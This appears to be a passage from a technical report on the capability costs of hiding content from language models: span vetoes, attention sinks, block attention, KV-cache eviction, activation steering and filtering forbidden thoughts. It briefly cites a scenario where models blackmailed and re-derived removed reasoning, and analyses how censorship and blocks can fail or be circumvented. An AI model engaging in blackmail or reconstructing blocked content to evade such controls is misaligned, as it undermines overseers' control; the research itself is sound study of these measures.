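Suppose a law firm's AI assistant has to predict whether a supplier will agree to end a contract early. A confidential clause states whether the supplier would receive a fee for agreeing. Half of the contracts include the fee, and suppliers agree in 90% of those and 10% of the others. The assistant can be right 90% of the time if it can read the clause. If the clause is blocked and the assistant has no other clue, it can only guess, so its accuracy falls by 40 percentage points to 50%.

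Now suppose the assistant may read an email that hints at whether there is a fee, and the hint is right with probability $q$. If the email contains no other clue about the supplier, the best the assistant can do is follow the hint, which gives an accuracy of $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$:

| How often the hint is right | Best accuracy without the clause | Accuracy lost by blocking the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 50% | 40 points |
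| 80% | 74% | 16 points |
| 95% | 86% | 4 points |
| 100% | 90% | 0 points |

The left column also shows how often the assistant could work out the blocked clause from the email. When there is a near-perfect proxy, blocking therefore barely reduces capability and is also ineffective, because the model still has almost all of the information. An operator who finds that a block barely reduces capability should check whether the content was irrelevant or a proxy replaced it.

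Blocking content $C$ loses no information about an outcome $Y$ when $C$ adds nothing to what the permitted text $X$ reveals about $Y$, so that $P(Y \mid X, C) = P(Y \mid X)$. For example, if an applicant's finances already contain everything their religion could reveal about repayment, hiding their religion cannot worsen the bank's best possible predictions.

Blocking content can also leave accuracy unchanged if the content affects the probabilities but never the best answer. In the earlier example, the bank's staff approved 50% of applicants from religion A and 70% of those from religion B with the same finances. If the groups are equally large, a model predicting these decisions can be right 60% of the time by always predicting approval, and knowing the applicant's religion doesn't improve that. But if the model is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities, knowing the religion improves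 its predictions by about 0.03 bits per decision. A developer who scored the model this way against past decisions would report a loss, but the model would have lost only some of its ability to imitate the staff's bias.

These formulas describe the best possible reader, and a real model falls short of it. If $g_{\text{with}}$ and $g_{\text{without}}$ are the model's shortfalls in the two conditions, then

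$$\text{actual loss} = \Delta + (g_{\text{without}} - g_{\text{with}}).$$

The term in brackets is the mismatch cost. It can be negative, because distracting content can make a model perform worse. This is why accuracy rose when Huynh and colleagues removed the irrelevant images.

### Attention sinks

Masking the first few tokens of a text can ruin a model's output even if those tokens contain nothing useful. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had Llama-2-13B process a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only 1,024 tokens in its KV cache. When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the model's perplexity was 5.40. When it held only the latest 1,024, perplexity rose to 5,158. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content made little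 difference.

This happens because the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful. Nearly every token can attend to the first few tokens, and heads learn during training to put unneeded attention on them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink, and 6% and 4% to two other tokens. Without the sink, those two tokens get 60% and 40%. The head's output now comes entirely from tokens that had received only 10% of its attention, and this happens in many heads at once. The damage varies between models. In Falcon-7B, removing the first tokens raised perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

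A span veto may do less harm if it applies from the start. Xiao and colleagues' cache held entries that the model had computed while the first tokens were still readable. When they recomputed the cache from the recent tokens alone, the model worked well, probably because the oldest remaining token became the sink. If a veto covers the opening of a document, the first token after the span can attend only to itself, as a normal first token does, so it might also become the sink. Until someone tests this, the earlier advice to keep the first token out of a masked span still applies.

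The gates that Qiu and colleagues studied greatly reduce attention to the first token, but not every gate does. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that a version with one gate value shared by all heads still left 30.1% of attention on the first token. They also note that the report on Kimi K3, a recent model with gated attention, includes benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks. Their own experiments did not reproduce the benefit of gating, but the models they tested had only about a million parameters. An operator therefore can't assume that masking the first tokens is safe in a newer model.

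### Documents that cannot read one another

Work on making models faster provides the clearest measurements of mismatch. When a model answers from several retrieved documents, each document's cache entries normally depend on the documents before it. If the model encodes each document separately, a server can store the entries and reuse them in any combination. The question can still attend to every document, so almost no capability should be lost to missing information, and nearly all of the loss should come from mismatch.

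Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, tried this with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on four sets of questions. They compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the same data with ordinary attention:

| Attention | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 74.8% | 61.5% | 75.8% | 71.3% |
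| Separate documents, no adaptation | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.3% | 66.5% | 50.0% |
| Separate documents, after fine-tuning | 72.2% | 72.3% | 60.4% | 75.1% | 70.0% |

Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell most on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from different documents. Fine-tuning for about 800 steps removed nearly all of the loss. When the researchers switched ordinary attention back on, the model did as well as it had before fine-tuning.

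This recovery did not extend to every task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, tested the fine-tuned model on LongBench, a broader set of long-text tasks. It scored 32.8 with separate blocks, while the original model scored 40.4 with ordinary attention. Most of the drop came from one category, where the score fell from 65.7 to 12.2. One task in that category is to identify which numbered paragraph matches a summary, and the paragraph's number is at the start of its block, where attention behaves abnormally.

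Their solution places four special tokens at the start of each block to serve as sinks, and trains the model to imitate a copy that uses ordinary attention. Qwen3-14B then scored 42.5 with separate blocks, almost the same as the original model's 42.7. But the new training had also raised the model's score with ordinary attention to 44.8, so separating the blocks lowered the score by about two points. In a smaller model, leaving out the special tokens lowered the average from 40.9 to 38.2.

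Yang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *APE*, reduced the mismatch without any training. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 2, separate encoding had lowered performance by an average of 4.9% on tasks with retrieved documents and 49% on tasks with worked examples. They made three changes:

- They put one shared prefix before all the documents, so that the question does not encounter a new sink at the start of each one.
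- They sharpened the attention to the documents, which separate encoding had spread too evenly.
- They rescaled the total attention that the documents receive.

In their main tests, the method kept 98% of ordinary performance with retrieved documents and 93% with worked examples.

Small models can depend completely on the mask they were trained with. Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a mask that let prompt tokens attend to later ones as well as earlier ones. When they tested it with the ordinary mask, which blocks attention to later tokens, accuracy on three multiple-choice tests fell from between 69% and 78% to 50%, 32% and 23%, close to the roughly 50%, 33% and 25% expected from guessing.

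A span veto usually blocks far fewer connections than these masks do, so the mismatch may reduce capability much less. If it doesn't, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model with randomly placed vetoes. CASE trained its models before masking the question, and they kept their accuracy, which suggests that this could work.

### Code review with a hidden block

The span veto has no effect on documents without a marked span, so it doesn't change scores on ordinary benchmarks. Any loss of capability has to be measured on documents that have one. The best evidence comes from the code review test described earlier, in which Russinovich put a security flaw inside the marked span of each of 18 files.

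| Model | Flagged with the block readable | Flagged under the veto | Flagged with a harmless block instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 of 18 | 5 or 6 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Qwen3-Coder 80B | 18 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

(Russinovich had a judge model score the Gemma answers twice, and its verdicts differed on one file.)

Under the veto, the function appeared to the reviewer to have a name and inputs but no body. The reviewer often reported that the code was incomplete or guessed at a flaw from the name and inputs, sometimes naming the right kind. These guesses depended on the task. When asked to explain the code instead of reviewing it, Qwen3-Coder mentioned a vulnerability in 13 files with the block readable and in only one under the veto.

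Most of the lost detections result from missing information, since no reviewer can reliably find a flaw in code it cannot read. But when the model complains that a function body is missing, it also reports a false error, because the function is complete in the full file. Deleting the block would cause the same mistake. An operator might prevent it by telling the model that some text has been withheld.

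Russinovich measured general capability in the six models he trained to imitate the veto. Five lost at most 1.6 points on each of three benchmarks, and the sixth, Gemma 4 31B, lost about 3.5 points on two of them. Those losses come from changing the weights, so they don't show how the veto itself affects capability. He leaves measuring the veto's usefulness to future work.

Such a study could separate the two causes of lost accuracy by first masking passages irrelevant to the question. The model would lose no useful information, so any drop in accuracy would come from mismatch. Masking relevant passages of the same length in the same places would then show how much the missing information adds to the drop.

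### Longer reasoning after cache removal

Removing part of what a model has already written can make it reason for longer. The evidence comes from KV cache eviction, which permanently drops entries during a long chain of thought to save memory. Tian, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *SkipKV*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They compared the full cache with R-KV, an existing method that drops tokens it judges redundant:

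| Cache size | Accuracy | Average length of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 46.7% | 11,132 tokens |
| 37% | 36.7% | 11,403 tokens |
| 27% | 33.3% | 12,109 tokens |
| 20% | 36.7% | 12,000 tokens |

The accuracy figures differ by only three or four problems. Outputs grew by at most 9%, though the 16,384-token limit may hide some of the growth. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, outputs were also longer than normal at every cache size tested.

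In one example, the model evaluated $(1+2i)6 - 3i$, found the answer, $6+9i$, and then checked it repeatedly, generating 1,517 tokens in total. The cache had kept scattered pieces of the answer and dropped the rest. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model was regenerating steps that were no longer in the cache.

Other studies found more serious failures. *Back from the Future: Key-Value Cache Management by Counter-Causal Surprise* (2026) reports 50.0% accuracy on 90 AIME problems with the full cache, and 36.7% with the best eviction method when the cache held at most 4,096 tokens. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that dropping a few entries with unusually large values sends models into repetitive loops.

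Eviction removes far more text than most operators would want to block, and uses different criteria to select it. Still, if an operator removes a forbidden sentence from a chain of thought, the model may derive it again, as the models in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario often did. That would bring the content back and make the answer slower.

### What steering does to general benchmarks

Activation edits also reduce capability, because they give later layers inputs unlike those in training. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on two models and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together as steering gets stronger. No method had a better trade-off between the two than describing the wanted behaviour in the prompt. Steering can still be useful when an operator needs a strong effect and accepts the side effects.

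The loss of capability varies widely. Many studies measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes typically below 5%, both on MMLU and on a test of factual recall. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while another kept the score within about three points of the original. The first method was supposed to correct only tokens that seemed dishonest, but it also misidentified neutral ones as dishonest.

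Capability loss can also depend on which tokens are edited. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that existing methods, even at their best settings, made a model answer MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses when they steered every token. The paper's own method also steered every token in that test but had only small side effects. Damage from steering every token is a concern for anyone trying to exclude a concept, because an edit to only the last token of the prompt would leave the concept readable at all the earlier ones.

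MMLU may also miss some of the damage. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) calls it "dose-blind" and relies mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions. A written solution gives small errors more chances to accumulate than a single multiple-choice answer does. However, MMLU scores did fall in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) as researchers steered a model more strongly along a direction for "evil".

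Any single benchmark will miss some side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these side effects, so checking which directions overlap isn't enough to predict them.

An edit may reduce capability partly by removing information that the task requires. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge the form of an argument instead of its content. Fluency held up at steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and became clearly worse from 0.8. Performance fell sharply on factual questions but often fell less on formal logic. Answering a factual question depends on the meaning of the words, which such an edit suppresses, while much of that meaning is unnecessary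 for formal logic.

In Belrose and colleagues' erasure experiment, removing part-of-speech information made the model perform worse, but removing random directions did no measurable harm. The loss therefore probably came from the missing grammatical information rather than from the editing itself, although removing random directions may also disturb the model less.

### Censorship over long tasks

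Lucassen argues that blocking "forbidden thoughts" could do more harm the longer a task lasts. If a model's ability to reassess its work also leads it to question its values, suppressing those questions may damage that ability. The model would then miss ordinary mistakes and continue with an approach it should have dropped.

He thinks this could happen even if the censor never edits the model's activations and only discards forbidden outputs. An invented example shows how. Suppose 1% of runs are damaged, in the sense that the model has largely stopped reconsidering anything. At each step, a healthy run produces a forbidden thought with probability 1%, and a damaged run with probability 0.1%. The operator keeps only runs that never produce one:

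| Number of steps | Healthy runs that survive | Damaged runs that survive | Damaged share of the surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 99% |

Over a long enough task, the filter selects almost entirely for models that have stopped reconsidering. The effect should be weaker if the filter discards only the offending step and lets the run continue, as in Lucassen's test with prime factors, because runs that still reconsider can then survive. But if a model returns to the forbidden thought more and more often, the filter has to reject most of what it writes, and the remaining options may be poor.

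In a discussion of the argument, Lucassen suggested a compromise in which the model can freely reconsider recent, low-level decisions but not its top-level goals, and is restarted when it gets stuck. A reader objected that a model unable to notice old mistakes could solve moderately hard problems at most. They disagree about how often difficult work requires questioning a decision made long ago.

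No published experiment appears to have tested whether censorship does more harm as tasks get longer. The closest evidence comes from studies that suppress reconsidering on short tasks, such as the banned-word experiments described earlier. In a related test in SkipKV, Tian and colleagues steered the model away from checking its work and switching approaches, steering harder the more often it did either. With the cache at 20% of its normal size, this shortened the output from 11,332 to 8,860 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 40%.

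That result is mildly reassuring, but the test had only 30 problems, and the steering made reconsidering less common without blocking it. Wrong answers contained about twice as much checking and switching as right ones, but harder problems probably cause both more checking and more errors, so the difference is not good evidence that these steps are useless. The test also used mathematics problems, which give a model little reason to question its goals. Testing Lucassen's argument would require applying the same censorship throughout tasks that take hours or days, and measuring how the loss in capability changes with the length of the task.
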